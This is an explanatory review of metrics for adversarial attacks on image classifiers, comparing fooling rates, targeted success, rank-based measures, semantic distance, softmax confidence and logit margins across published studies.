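The term 1(…) is one when the statement in brackets is true and zero otherwise. (The paper prints ≠ where this formula has =, which would count the misses. Its results only make sense with =.) These are the results for EfficientNetV2-B0 with targets from WordNet:

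| Attack | Similar target: label changed | Similar target: target reached | Dissimilar target: label changed | Dissimilar target: target reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CW | 29% | 30% | 4% | 4% |
| FGSM | 91% | 27% | 88% | 2% |
| SPSA | 92% | 22% | 92% | 2% |
| MIM | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| PGD | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With dissimilar targets, FGSM changed 88% of the labels but produced the intended label only 2% of the time. Nearly all the changes that the fooling rate counts as successes were to some other wrong class. An attack aimed at a dissimilar class therefore may not produce a dissimilar label, so a researcher has to check what the classifier predicted.

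CW, by contrast, either reached its target or left the label unchanged, presumably because it returned the original image after a failed search. (Its target rate can slightly exceed its fooling rate, because an image that the classifier already mislabels as the target counts as a hit without any change.) Its 4% is surprising next to Carlini and Wagner's results, where CW reached even the hardest targets for every image. The classifiers differ, but the most likely explanation is that Filus and Cruz-Duarte gave the attack a shorter or more restricted search. Their figures are therefore poor evidence that CW itself is weak at finding distant classes.

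For PGD, the choice of target made almost no difference to the success rate on any of the three classifiers. Dissimilar targets may still be harder for a good search method to reach, because success rates can't show differences in difficulty once an attack has enough budget and steps to reach every target. Carlini and Wagner's attacks also succeeded every time, but they needed larger changes to the image for harder targets. Even in this experiment, MIM's success rate on ResNet50V2 fell from 94% to 80% when CLIP chose the targets.

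### Measuring where the labels landed

The Dissimilarity Metric (DM), which Filus had introduced in earlier work with Domańska, measures how far the predicted label is from the correct one, whether or not the attack reached its target. It takes its idea of similarity from the classifier under attack. The last layer of the network has a set of weights for each class, and the metric treats these weights as a template for the class. For each correct class, it ranks the other classes from the most similar template to the least similar. The metric is roughly

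DM = (1/N) Σ rᵢ / (K − 1)

where K is the number of classes and rᵢ is the place of the predicted label in the list for image i's correct class. A correct prediction counts as zero. On ImageNet, a classifier that always confused the correct class with its nearest neighbor would score about 0.001, and one that always chose the most distant class would score 1. This list depends only on the correct class, so it's different from the ranked list that the classifier produces for a particular image.

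With targets from CLIP, the mean DM over all 15 combinations of attack and classifier was 0.13 for similar targets and 0.31 for dissimilar ones. Images that kept their correct label lower both means. Dividing the means by the average fooling rates, 83% and 77%, gives roughly 0.15 and 0.40 per changed label.

The lowest mean for a single combination with CLIP's dissimilar targets was 0.01. Filus and Cruz-Duarte take such low values as a sign that weaker attacks can still produce labels close to the correct class. A simpler explanation is that CW changed hardly any labels with these targets.

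The highest means are more informative, because they show how far away the dissimilar targets can be. A wrong label picked at random would score about 0.5 on average. PGD reached at least 99% of its dissimilar targets from WordNet and CLIP on every classifier, so its scores are effectively those of the targets themselves. Its mean scores can't have exceeded the highest mean for any combination, which was 0.49 for WordNet's dissimilar targets and 0.57 for CLIP's. So, measured by the classifiers' weights, the classes least similar according to WordNet are on average no further away than random ones, and those least similar according to CLIP are at most slightly further. The paper calls these targets the worst case, but they may be closer to Carlini and Wagner's average case.

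The similar targets don't match the classifiers' weights very well either. The mean DM was 0.12 with WordNet and 0.13 with CLIP, which is about 120 places down the list instead of one. It was 0.19 with BERT and 0.22 with TinyLLAMA. Some of this mismatch comes from attacks that ended in a class other than their target.

### Who decides which classes are similar?

*Beyond Accuracy*, a study of how vision networks come to represent similarity, treats similarity of meaning as an approximation of how people sort objects, for instance by what they do or how species evolved, which may not be visible in a photograph. *Semantic Depth Matters* (2025) instead computes similarity from the network, checks it against the network's most frequent errors, and uses WordNet as a reference that people can understand.

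In *Cleaner Adversarial CAPTCHAs*, Litman and Hajaj (2026) report a case where the target closer in meaning to the original class was harder to reach. They alter images so that people can still recognize them but software can't, and they want targets that need little visible noise. Making a classifier mistake a Shetland sheepdog for a sea lion, another mammal, took 175 steps with a noise setting of 0.145. Making it choose "hognose snake" took 76 steps with a setting of 0.025. This is only one photograph, and perhaps something in its colors or textures favored the snake. Litman and Hajaj choose targets from the classes a network often confuses, or from its probabilities for the particular image, and neither method uses the meaning of the labels.

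Filus and Cruz-Duarte object to choosing each image's target class from the classifier's probabilities for that image. The least likely class may depend on the background or on another object in the image, so it's hard to explain why an image got its target or to repeat the test on another classifier. They also object to using the classifier's weights, because each network arranges the classes differently. A fixed list based on language avoids both problems.

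WordNet has its own drawbacks as the source of that list. Someone has to match the dataset's labels to WordNet entries by hand. The Wu-Palmer score also depends on only three depths, so many distant classes tie for last place, and the target then depends on how the sorting algorithm orders them.

Similarities between embeddings rarely tie, and a program can compute embeddings for any list of names. In the experiments, the dissimilar targets from all three language-based sources were somewhat harder to reach than WordNet's, with average success rates of 39% to 41%, compared with 44%. But ambiguous names can cause errors. ImageNet has two classes called "crane", a bird and a machine, and a text model that gets only the names would give both the same embedding.

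Some target classes are also hard to reach from almost any original class. In tests of the CLIP-based attack in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, 95.3% of attacks aimed at the CIFAR-100 class "bicycle" succeeded against a ResNet, but only 14.6% of those aimed at "road" did. The paper attributes this to classifiers recognizing some classes by features such as color, which a small change to the image can't easily reproduce. On ImageNet, "Labrador" was one of the difficult targets, although the dataset includes many other dog breeds. A low success rate therefore doesn't prove that the target is dissimilar to the original class.

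### Starting rank and transfer

A class's place in the clean ranking predicts how hard it is to reach when an attacker has to build the attack on a substitute network, though the ranking has drawbacks as a basis for choosing targets. *On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) measured how often attacks built on a substitute network produced the chosen label on another network, with targets at six places in the clean ranking.

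They compared three losses. With the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the target's logit is p − 1, where p is the target's probability on the substitute. As p approaches 1, the gradient approaches zero and the attack stalls, even if the image would need to change more to fool another network. The logit loss is the negative of the target's logit, so its gradient is always −1. Po+Trip, an older remedy for the shrinking gradient, makes the gradient grow as the attack proceeds.

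| Target's place in the clean ranking | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2nd | 89.9% | 82.6% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 77.6% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 58.4% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 49.1% | 65.1% |
| 1000th | 25.1% | 38.2% | 52.8% |

Cross-entropy does best when the target is the class the classifier ranks second, and worst when the target is ranked tenth or lower. When the target is ranked last, the logit loss succeeds more than twice as often as cross-entropy. Testing only second-ranked targets would therefore have wrongly favored cross-entropy.

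Stopping an attack early can hide the same difference. Zhao and colleagues built attacks on a ResNet-50 and tried them on a DenseNet-121, using the dataset's preassigned targets. After 20 steps, attacks using cross-entropy succeeded 26.9% of the time and those using the logit loss 29.3%. After 300 steps, the rates were 42.6% and 72.5%.

Later work found that distant targets are still harder, though better methods lose less. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Everywhere Attack*, noticed that different networks look for the same target in different parts of an image. Their method attacks many blocks of the image at once, each towards the same target, in the hope that at least one is where the other network looks. They built attacks on a ResNet-50 and averaged the results over four other networks:

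| Attack | Random target | Least likely target |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 21.1% | 11.3% |
| Cross-entropy with blocks | 36.8% | 30.8% |
| Logit | 38.6% | 25.8% |
| Logit with blocks | 49.7% | 36.1% |

The success rate of plain cross-entropy fell by almost half when the target changed from a random class to the least likely one. With the blocks added, it fell by only about a sixth. The logit attack's success rate fell by a third without the blocks and by a little over a quarter with them.

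A targeted attack can change the output substantially even if the target class doesn't come first. *Investigating Top k White Box and Transferable Black Box Attack* (2022) points out that a success rate only records whether the class of interest came first, and proposes reporting its rank instead. The targeted success rate counts an attack that raises the target from last place to second as a failure, the same as one that leaves its rank unchanged.

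Zhao and colleagues also tried their attacks on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service that returns up to ten labels per image. They used 100 images that the service had labeled correctly. The cross-entropy and logit attacks each removed the correct label from the list for 51 images, but the target label appeared for only 7 images with cross-entropy and 18 with the logit loss.

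## How far the old and new labels move in the ranking

The fooling rate is the same whether an attack moves the correct class to second place or to 900th. *FDA* (Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu, 2019) proposed two measures based on rank. They track the old label, which the network ranks first for the clean image, and the new label, which it ranks first after the attack.

Old Label New Rank (OLNR) is the old label's rank in the classifier's output after the attack, and New Label Old Rank (NLOR) is the new label's rank for the clean image. Ganeshan and colleagues average each over the images whose label changed, so both averages are at least 2 and, on ImageNet, at most 1,000.

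The table applies them to the four-class poodle example, with a third attack, C, added.

| | Toy poodle | Miniature poodle | Cocker spaniel | Snowmobile | OLNR | NLOR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.36 | 0.015 | 0.005 | | |
| Attack A | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.015 | 0.005 | 2 | 2 |
| Attack B | 0.005 | 0.015 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 4 | 4 |
| Attack C | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 2 | 4 |

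In attack C, the class that had ranked last becomes the new label, but the toy poodle drops only to a close second. C would rate as highly as B on NLOR alone, but no higher than A on OLNR alone. Conversely, an output of (0.02, 0.90, 0.05, 0.03) scores 4 on OLNR but 2 on NLOR, because the toy poodle drops to last place while the new label is only the previous runner-up.

### An attack on every layer

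Ganeshan and colleagues designed the Feature Disruptive Attack (FDA) to score high on both measures. Its loss depends on the activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next, rather than on the logits or softmax probabilities that most attacks use.

A layer of a convolutional network produces a grid of positions, with many activations at each position, one per channel. FDA first runs the clean image through the network and computes the mean across channels at every position. It treats activations above that mean as support for the current prediction and the rest as non-support. This division stays fixed during the attack. For each layer i, the attack then tries to increase

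Lᵢ = log ‖non-supporting activations‖ − log ‖supporting activations‖

where both sets of activations come from the attacked image and ‖·‖ is the L2 norm. FDA adds up Lᵢ over all the layers with a non-linearity and changes the pixels to raise the total, within an L∞ budget.

Suppose one position has four channels with clean activations of 6, 1, 1 and 0. The mean is 2, so only the 6 counts as support, and L is ln √2 − ln 6, or about −1.45. If the attack changes the activations to 2, 4, 3 and 0, L becomes ln 5 − ln 2, or about 0.92. The attack has weakened the strongest feature and strengthened two that were nearly absent. The calculation doesn't involve any class, so the new label depends on how the last layer classifies the changed features.

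Ganeshan and colleagues acknowledge that a high activation doesn't necessarily support the prediction, and the choice of cutoff matters a lot. In *Supplementary for FDA* (2019), they used the median at each position as the cutoff instead of the mean. On Inception v3, the fooling rate fell only from 100% to 95%, but the average OLNR fell from 693 to 157. Later feature-level attacks dropped the cutoff. In *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025), Luo, Ge and Wang describe several that weight each feature by its average gradient over altered copies of the image. These attacks are designed to transfer to other networks, and Luo and colleagues score them by success rate, not by rank.

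The argument for attacking features is that other attacks leave much of the clean image's information inside the network. Ganeshan and colleagues first supported this claim with feature inversion, which searches for an image that would produce a given set of activations. The images recovered from PGD's activations looked much like those recovered from the clean image's activations, but the images recovered from FDA's did not.

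"FDA: Feature Disruptive Attack" also measured the cosine distance between clean and attacked activations just before the last layer, which is 0 when the two point in the same direction and 1 when they are perpendicular. On ResNet-152 with a budget of 8/255, the distance was 0.81 for FDA and between 0.37 and 0.60 for three versions of PGD. On Inception v3, it was 0.55 for FDA and 0.51 for the closest PGD version, a much smaller gap. The inverted images therefore overstate the difference for some networks.

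### Four attacks with similar fooling rates

The three versions of PGD differ only in their loss. PGD-ML ("most likely") makes the old label less probable. PGD-LL makes the least likely class more probable. PGD-CW uses a logit difference from Carlini and Wagner to push the highest-ranked wrong class above the old label. Ganeshan and colleagues ran all four attacks on ImageNet-style pictures from a 2017 competition. The table shows their results averaged over five normally trained networks.

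| Attack | Fooling rate (4/255, 5 steps) | NLOR | OLNR | Fooling rate (16/255, 20 steps) | NLOR | OLNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD-CW | 97.1% | 27 | 46 | 99.9% | 62 | 107 |
| PGD-ML | 97.1% | 68 | 346 | 99.9% | 132 | 595 |
| PGD-LL | 85.3% | 473 | 117 | 99.9% | 991 | 526 |
| FDA | 98.8% | 472 | 501 | 100% | 634 | 800 |

At the larger budget, the fooling rates are nearly equal, but the average NLOR ranges from 62 to 991. PGD-CW is by far the weakest attack on both rank measures.

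At the smaller budget, PGD-ML and PGD-LL each do well on only one measure because of the losses they use. PGD-ML pushes the old label down but doesn't determine which class replaces it, and a similar class is usually the easiest replacement. PGD-LL targets a distant class, but its cross-entropy gradient pushes every other class down in proportion to that class's probability, so it has little effect on the old label once that label has become improbable.

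In Ganeshan and colleagues' own figures, PGD-LL is well ahead of FDA on NLOR at the larger budget, although they write that FDA is superior on all three measures. PGD-LL's lead is expected because it targets the class with the highest possible NLOR. FDA's advantage is that it scores high on both ranking measures at once.

A wrong label picked at random would have an average NLOR of 501. FDA's average was 472 at the smaller budget, so its new labels were typically about as far down the clean ranking as random ones. Its OLNR of 800 at the larger budget is well above the random average, so it must often have pushed the old label towards the bottom of the ranking.

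Ganeshan and colleagues also tested the attacks on Show and Tell, a network that writes captions for pictures and has no classes to rank. It uses a version of Inception v3 that its developers had trained further for captioning. The researchers built attacks on the original Inception v3 with a budget of 8/255 and gave the attacked images to the captioner. The table shows the captioner's CIDEr score, which measures agreement with captions written by people, next to the rank measures for Inception v3 at the same budget.

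| Input | Caption score | NLOR | OLNR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean images | 103.2 | | |
| PGD-ML | 48.0 | 127 | 671 |
| PGD-LL | 47.1 | 952 | 327 |
| FDA | 4.9 | 581 | 768 |
| White noise | 2.8 | | |

FDA made the captions almost as bad as those for pure noise, which is good evidence that it destroys information other attacks leave in place. But neither rank measure predicts the damage. PGD-ML and PGD-LL have very different ranks but nearly the same caption score, and PGD-ML's captions are far better than FDA's even though their OLNRs are close. NLOR and OLNR describe the classifier's output, and large changes in them are not proof that the underlying features are ruined.

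FDA is still used as a baseline. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (Krishnamurthy Ramanaik, Callies and colleagues, 2026) tested it alongside five other existing attacks and a new one on three models that answer questions about pictures. The new attack, which steers activations towards directions that the next layer almost cancels out, did the most damage on all three. Since these models produce text rather than a ranked list of classes, the researchers compared the wording and meaning of the answers before and after the attack.

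### Fooling rate at rank K

An average rank doesn't show how many images had their old label pushed down a long way. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, proposed a measure that does, the fooling rate at rank K:

FR@K = (1/N) Σ 1(old label's rank after the attack > K)

With K = 1, this is the ordinary fooling rate. A rank above K means that at least K classes now outrank the old label. The paper has K − 1 here, which is a slip. In the poodle example, attacks A and C succeed only at K = 1, while B succeeds up to K = 3.

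The idea comes from an earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), which defines a general fooling rate as (R − M)/R. Here M is any performance score, computed by comparing the attacked output with the clean output instead of the true answer, and R is the maximum value of M. Using top-K accuracy as M gives FR@K.

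FR@K is closely related to OLNR. An old label at rank r counts as a success for every K from 1 to r − 1, so the sum of FR@K over all K is the average rank minus one, with failed attacks counted as rank 1. Mopuri and colleagues report the area under the FR@K curve up to K = 100, which is roughly the average rank with each rank capped at 100.

They compared seven attacks on 10,000 ImageNet images that the networks had classified correctly. Two of the attacks, UAP and GD-UAP, are universal, meaning that they add one fixed pattern to every image. GD-UAP makes its pattern without any images, by searching for one that excites the network's layers as strongly as possible. I-FGSM-LL is the least-likely-class attack of Kurakin and colleagues. DeepFool approximates the boundaries around an image as flat and moves the image across the nearest one. The budget was 10/255, except for DeepFool and CW, which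 have no fixed limit. These are the areas under the curves:

| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| I-FGSM-LL | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| GD-UAP | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| UAP | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| DeepFool and CW (each) | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

DeepFool changed nearly every label, almost always by swapping the top two classes, and it never pushed the old label below third place in any of the 10,000 images. This is the clearest confirmation so far that an attack that stops at the nearest boundary barely changes the ranking.

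The result for CW depends more on its settings. Mopuri and colleagues found that a higher learning rate improved CW's scores on all their measures but visibly distorted the images, so they kept the default. The 0.02 therefore applies only to CW with small changes to the images.

PGD has the highest area on every network, but the area only measures how far the old label moves. On 800 images from 117 dog breeds, the image-specific attacks frequently made GoogLeNet mistake one breed for another. An attack can evidently push the correct breed far down the ranking and still make the network predict another breed of dog, much as PGD-ML combined a high OLNR with a low NLOR.

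### Distance in meaning and in appearance

FR@K doesn't depend on which class becomes the new label, so Mopuri and colleagues added two measures that compare the old and new labels. The semantic measure, QI-Wup, counts an image only if the Wu-Palmer similarity of the two labels in WordNet is below 0.7. The visual measure, QI-Vis, counts an image only if the cosine similarity between the network's last-layer weights for the two classes is below 0.1. Both are averaged over all the test images, and images whose label the attack fails to change count as zero.

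The researchers chose these thresholds because about 95% of the similarities between ImageNet classes fall below them. The measures exclude near misses but don't distinguish between other wrong labels. A random wrong label would pass about 95% of the time, so a high score shows that the new label isn't closely related to the old one, not that it is unusually distant. Lowering the semantic threshold doesn't help much, because few attacks then score at all and the differences between them disappear.

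The universal attacks generally did more semantic damage than the image-specific ones. Mopuri and colleagues attribute this to "sink" classes, a small set of labels that receive most of the attacked images. With UAP on GoogLeNet, the new labels for 50,000 images came from only 17% of the classes. If an attack sends dogs, trucks and mushrooms to the same few labels, most of the images will get an unrelated label, even though the attack does not depend on what each image shows. UAP can therefore have a high semantic score despite pushing the old label down much less than PGD does.

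Among the image-specific attacks, I-FGSM-LL did the most semantic damage, and DeepFool and CW generally did the least. In one of DeepFool's exceptions, GoogLeNet confused brain coral with jackfruit. This counts as semantic damage because the two have a Wu-Palmer similarity of only 0.46, even though the new label had ranked second for the clean image. Both have a bumpy surface, and the network's weights for the two classes are more alike than those of most pairs, so the visual measure doesn't count the error.

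Which network appears most robust also depends on the measure. ResNet-152 had the smallest areas under the FR@K curves and the lowest semantic damage, but the highest visual damage. Part of the reason may be that QI-Vis takes its similarities from each network's own weights. Mopuri and colleagues found that the similarities varied little between their four networks, but with a fixed cutoff of 0.1, even small variations can change the counts.

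A graded measure avoids the cutoff. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses WordNet distances to weight the size of the change to the image. Under this weighting, a classifier that confuses an English foxhound with a fire truck should get a lower robust accuracy than one that confuses it with an Irish wolfhound. Graded measures haven't replaced the simple attack success rate, which the survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) still gives as the primary metric for classifiers.

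### When ranks mislead

Ranks don't reflect the size of the gaps between probabilities. Suppose an attack on the toy poodle produces (0.015, 0.97, 0.01, 0.005). It scores 2 and 2, the same as attack A, because the toy poodle is still second. But this attack lowers the toy poodle's probability from 0.62 to 0.015, whereas attack A lowers it only to 0.42.

The opposite error happens in the tail of a long list, where tiny differences in probability can move a class hundreds of places. In the targeted CW attack that Brama and colleagues ran on their poodle photograph, 613 classes had probabilities between 0.001 and 0.005. If the old label had been among them, its OLNR could have been anything from 2 to 613, while its probability would have varied by at most 0.004.

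NLOR has the same problem in the clean output. VGG-19 gave the top two classes, both poodles, about 99% of the probability for that photograph, leaving about 1% for the other 998. The order of those 998 classes can reflect real differences in similarity, but *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* warns that the bottom of the list may also depend on errors in the training labels. A move from 400th to 900th place probably means much less than a move from second to tenth, yet it changes the rank by 500 places rather than eight. One remedy is to use a score that gives less weight to changes lower in the ranking.

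Averaging makes this worse because a few extreme images can dominate the result. PGD-CW's average NLOR on Inception v3 was 21.95 at the smaller budget. The average would be almost the same, 21.96, if 98% of the new labels had ranked second and 2% had ranked last. A median or a full FR@K curve would show whether the new labels typically ranked around 22nd or second.

NLOR and OLNR also leave out every image whose label stayed the same, so an attack that usually fails can still score well. Ganeshan and colleagues' test on a defended CIFAR-10 network, with a budget of 8/255, shows how large this effect can be. The last two columns give the averages with each failure counted as rank 1.

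| Attack | Fooling rate | NLOR | OLNR | NLOR, all images | OLNR, all images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FDA | 7% | 3.72 | 2.88 | 1.19 | 1.13 |
| PGD-CW | 29% | 2.00 | 2.47 | 1.29 | 1.43 |

FDA leads on both published rank measures and trails on both recalculated ones. The published averages cover only the 7% of images on which FDA fooled the network, and the network may well have already been unsure about these. Both calculations are correct, but they measure different things, and a reader needs the fooling rate to tell a destructive attack that rarely works from a mild one that works more often.

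## Why softmax confidence is a poor measure of strength

Softmax confidence is a poor measure of strength, although it seems to capture the size of the gaps between classes, which ranks leave out. Researchers often call an adversarial example strong if the classifier gives the wrong label a high probability and weak if it gives it a low one. Ozbulak, De Neve and Van Messem (2018) argue against this habit in *How the Softmax Output is Misleading*. By strength they mean how readily an attacked image also fools a network that the attacker didn't use to build it, rather than search strength or output disturbance. Confidence is a poor guide to this kind of transfer and, for a different reason, to output disturbance.

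### Asking for a margin

The CW attack has a setting for confident errors. The loss term that Carlini and Wagner use is

f(x′) = max( max{zᵢ : i ≠ t} − z_t, −κ )

where the z are the logits for the attacked image x′, t is the target class, and κ (kappa) is a constant that the attacker chooses. With κ = 0, the default, the attack is content with a near tie. With a larger κ, it keeps going until the target's logit leads all the others by κ. This lead is called the logit margin.

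If the target class's logit exceeds each of the other K − 1 logits by a margin of at least κ, its softmax probability is at least 1/(1 + (K − 1)e^−κ). With ten classes, that minimum is 0.94 for κ = 5 and 0.9996 for κ = 10. With 1,000 classes, κ = 5 guarantees only 0.13, because the small probabilities of the other 999 classes can add up to a large total.

Carlini and Wagner describe κ as a control on the strength of adversarial examples, and they tested it by transfer. They trained two networks, each on half of MNIST, and built examples on one to fool the other. The success rate rose linearly as κ went from 0 to 20, then stayed near 100%. Half of that rise came after κ = 10, when confidence on the source network had less than 0.0004 left to gain. (When the receiving network used defensive distillation, an early defense, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.)

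The choice of κ can determine the result of a test. In *Tricking Adversarial Attacks To Fail* (2020), a defended CIFAR-10 classifier kept high accuracy against CW examples transferred from an undefended classifier when κ was 0, but not when κ was 40.

### One logit raised without limit

Ozbulak and colleagues pushed the margin much further. Their attack repeatedly changes the pixels in the direction that raises the target's logit:

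Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + α∇z_t(Xₙ)

(The paper prints a minus sign, which would lower the logit.) This rule does not depend on the probabilities, so the attack continues after confidence has reached 1. The paper calls the results over-optimized adversarial examples.

In one example, ResNet-50 labels the original photograph "arctic fox" with a confidence of 0.99. It labels three attacked versions "radio", each with a confidence of 1, but their logits for "radio" are about 100, 500 and 4,000. Across the genuine images in ImageNet's validation set, the network's highest logit for any class was about 52, and its highest for "radio" was about 23.

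In exact arithmetic, softmax confidence never reaches 1. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, it rounds to 1 once the top logit exceeds the only other significant logit by about 17, or 999 equal other logits by about 24. Raising the top logit beyond that point can't change the confidence.

Rounding also creates ties further down the ranked list, because every class whose logit is more than about 104 below the top one gets a probability of exactly zero. For images like these, anyone computing a rank measure such as OLNR has to use the logits.

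Total variation doesn't distinguish the three "radio" images either, since it is at least 0.99 for all of them. KL divergence does if it's computed from the logits. If the "radio" logit were 100 above the "arctic fox" logit, the fox class would contribute about 99 nats, and with a lead of 4,000 it would contribute about 3,960. KL would be infinite in the second case if it were computed from the rounded probabilities.

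The same thing happens with standard attacks. Ozbulak, Van Messem and De Neve (2019), in *Not All Adversarial Examples Require a Complex Defense*, tracked 1,000 examples made with iterative FGSM and with CW at κ = 40. Confidence reached 100% within a few steps, but the top logit kept rising.

### Two logits raised together

The other construction in the 2018 paper produces huge logits with modest confidence. It raises two classes, c and d, at once:

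Xₙ₊₁ = Xₙ + α∇z_c(Xₙ) + β∇z_d(Xₙ)

Whichever class is behind gets the larger multiplier, so neither runs away from the other. Both logits soon tower over the other 998, whose probabilities shrink to almost nothing. The confidence then depends only on the lead of c over d:

p_c = 1 / (1 + e^−(z_c − z_d))

When the top logit leads the second by 0.4, the softmax confidence is 0.60, whether the two logits are 20.4 and 20 or 400.4 and 400. The confidence doesn't change because adding a constant a to every logit multiplies every exponential in the softmax by e^a, and this factor cancels between the numerator and denominator. The attack raises only two of the logits, but the others contribute so little to the softmax that the confidence is still 0.60.

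Confidence can even fall while the top logit rises. If the two logits go from 30 and 20 to 50 and 49.6, confidence drops from 0.99995 to 0.60. An attack that raises two classes together can't push confidence below 0.5, but one that raises ten could bring it down to about 0.1. Judging strength by confidence would make such an example look weak.

### Transfer as a test of strength

To see whether confidence predicts transfer, Ozbulak and colleagues took 2,500 ImageNet images that AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50 all classified correctly. They built both kinds of adversarial example on each network over about 500 steps. After every step they recorded the top logit, the confidence, and whether the image also fooled the other two networks.

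Their main plots cover examples built on VGG-16 and tested on ResNet-50. For the over-optimized examples, confidence on VGG-16 jumped to 100% almost immediately and stayed there while more and more of the images fooled ResNet-50. For the two-class examples, confidence stayed at about 60% throughout the same increase. The other pairs of networks behaved similarly.

This is good evidence that confidence is a poor predictor of transfer, but the plots overstate how often the attacks transferred. The researchers removed the 200 to 500 examples for each pair of networks that still hadn't transferred at the end, so every curve reaches 100%. With those examples included, the final rates were between 80% and 92%.

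Ozbulak and colleagues also set no perturbation budget. Pixel values only had to stay between 0 and 255, so the change to the image could grow along with the logit, and either could have caused the extra transfer. They say that penalizing the size of the change would make it subtler without altering the pattern, but they give no results for that.

In *Logit Margin Matters*, Weng, Luo and colleagues (2023) ran targeted attacks between the same two architectures with a budget of 16/255. One of their losses was Zhao and colleagues' logit loss, which raises the target's logit much as the over-optimized construction does. ResNet-50 gave the target label to only 11.6% of the examples built on VGG-16. This test was harder than the 2018 experiment because it limited the change and counted only the target label, whereas the 2018 experiment seems to have counted any wrong label.

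Their main experiment varied the margin. With cross-entropy loss, the target's margin levels off at around 10 because the gradient vanishes. Dividing the logits by a constant T inside the loss delays this, so the margin can grow about T times as large. The table shows how often the other network chose the target label after 300 steps.

| Loss | ResNet-50 to VGG-16 | VGG-16 to ResNet-50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
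| Cross-entropy, T = 0.5 | 11.0% | 0.2% |
| Cross-entropy | 29.1% | 0.6% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 5 | 66.1% | 6.9% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 10 | 66.4% | 9.7% |
| Cross-entropy, T = 20 | 63.6% | 11.1% |
| Logit | 62.4% | 11.6% |

Plain cross-entropy already brings confidence on the source network close to 1, so confidence couldn't have predicted the gains from a larger T. A larger margin helps most when the target class ranks low for the clean image. In a separate test of transfer from ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, T = 5 raised the success rate from 77.4% to 91.3% for targets that ranked second for the clean image, and from 7.0% to 58.8% for those that ranked last.

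*When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) gives an inequality that helps to explain why margins matter. If a change to an image flips its label, the logits must have moved an L2 distance of at least the old label's original margin divided by √2. VGG-19's margin for the toy poodle photograph was about 0.5, so a flip there would prove only that the logits had moved by at least about 0.35.

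The proof compares two sets of logits, so it also works for two networks given the same image. They must assign the same label if the first network's margin is more than √2 times the distance between their logits. With a wider margin, the logits can therefore differ more without changing the label. A wide margin doesn't guarantee that an attack will transfer, because the networks' logits may differ far more on an image whose logits no genuine image could produce.

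*Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026), a paper on generating adversarial images, derives a guarantee in terms of probabilities instead. Under its assumptions, the share of networks that choose the target label is at least 1 − 2c/γ², where γ is the target's lead in probability and c limits the average mismatch between networks. With c = 0.05, the guarantee rises from 0.6 at γ = 0.5 to a maximum of 0.9 at γ = 1, the largest possible lead. All three "radio" images would get the same guarantee.

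The benefit of targeting the margin looks smaller in the most recent benchmark. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, built targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 with the same budget and number of steps. On VGG-16, the logit loss succeeded 22.8% of the time and Weng and colleagues' margin method 21.9%. Clean Feature Mixup, which blends features from clean images into the network's intermediate layers while it builds the attack, reached 54.2%.

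Wang and colleagues conclude that attacks on intermediate features consistently transfer better than attacks on the final logits. Their results don't fully support this, because FFT, which also works on intermediate features, reached only 11.5%.

Transfer also has problems as a test. It depends heavily on the pair of networks, as the two columns of Weng and colleagues' results show. In *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), transferred untargeted PGD examples succeeded 75% of the time against AlexNet and 92% against a large RegNet. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) concludes that transfer is hard to predict for individual images.

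Transfer doesn't measure output disturbance either. An attacked toy poodle that every network labels "miniature poodle" transfers perfectly, even though the change is small. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) found that attacks meant to alter the confidence rather than the label can do a lot of damage on one model and hardly any on others.

### Do logits do better?

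Logits do reveal over-optimized examples, because no genuine image comes near a logit of 4,000. In their 2019 paper, Ozbulak and colleagues used this to build a filter. For each class, they set a threshold at Q₃ + k(Q₃ − Q₁), where Q₁ and Q₃ are the 25th and 75th percentiles of the top logits of correctly classified training images. With k = 3, the filter wrongly flagged at most 0.07% of genuine images.

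They acknowledge that an attacker who knows about the filter can keep the logits below the threshold. Their coverage figures, such as 79% for ResNet-50, give the share of the logit range that the filter would reject, not the share of attacks it would catch. An ordinary CW example with κ = 0 would probably pass the filter.

The value of a logit means nothing on its own. Adding 1,000 to every bias in a network's last layer raises every logit by 1,000 and changes no probability. The ceiling of 52 therefore describes only one trained copy of ResNet-50. Margins avoid this problem because they are differences between logits, so the added constant cancels.

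But margins still depend on the scale of the network's logits. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a constant during training but not afterwards, so the network learns to produce much larger logits. With a constant of 100, Carlini and Wagner found that the logits' absolute values summed to 482 on average, compared with 5.8 for an ordinary network. A margin of 20 that would be unremarkable in the distilled network would therefore be enormous in the ordinary one.

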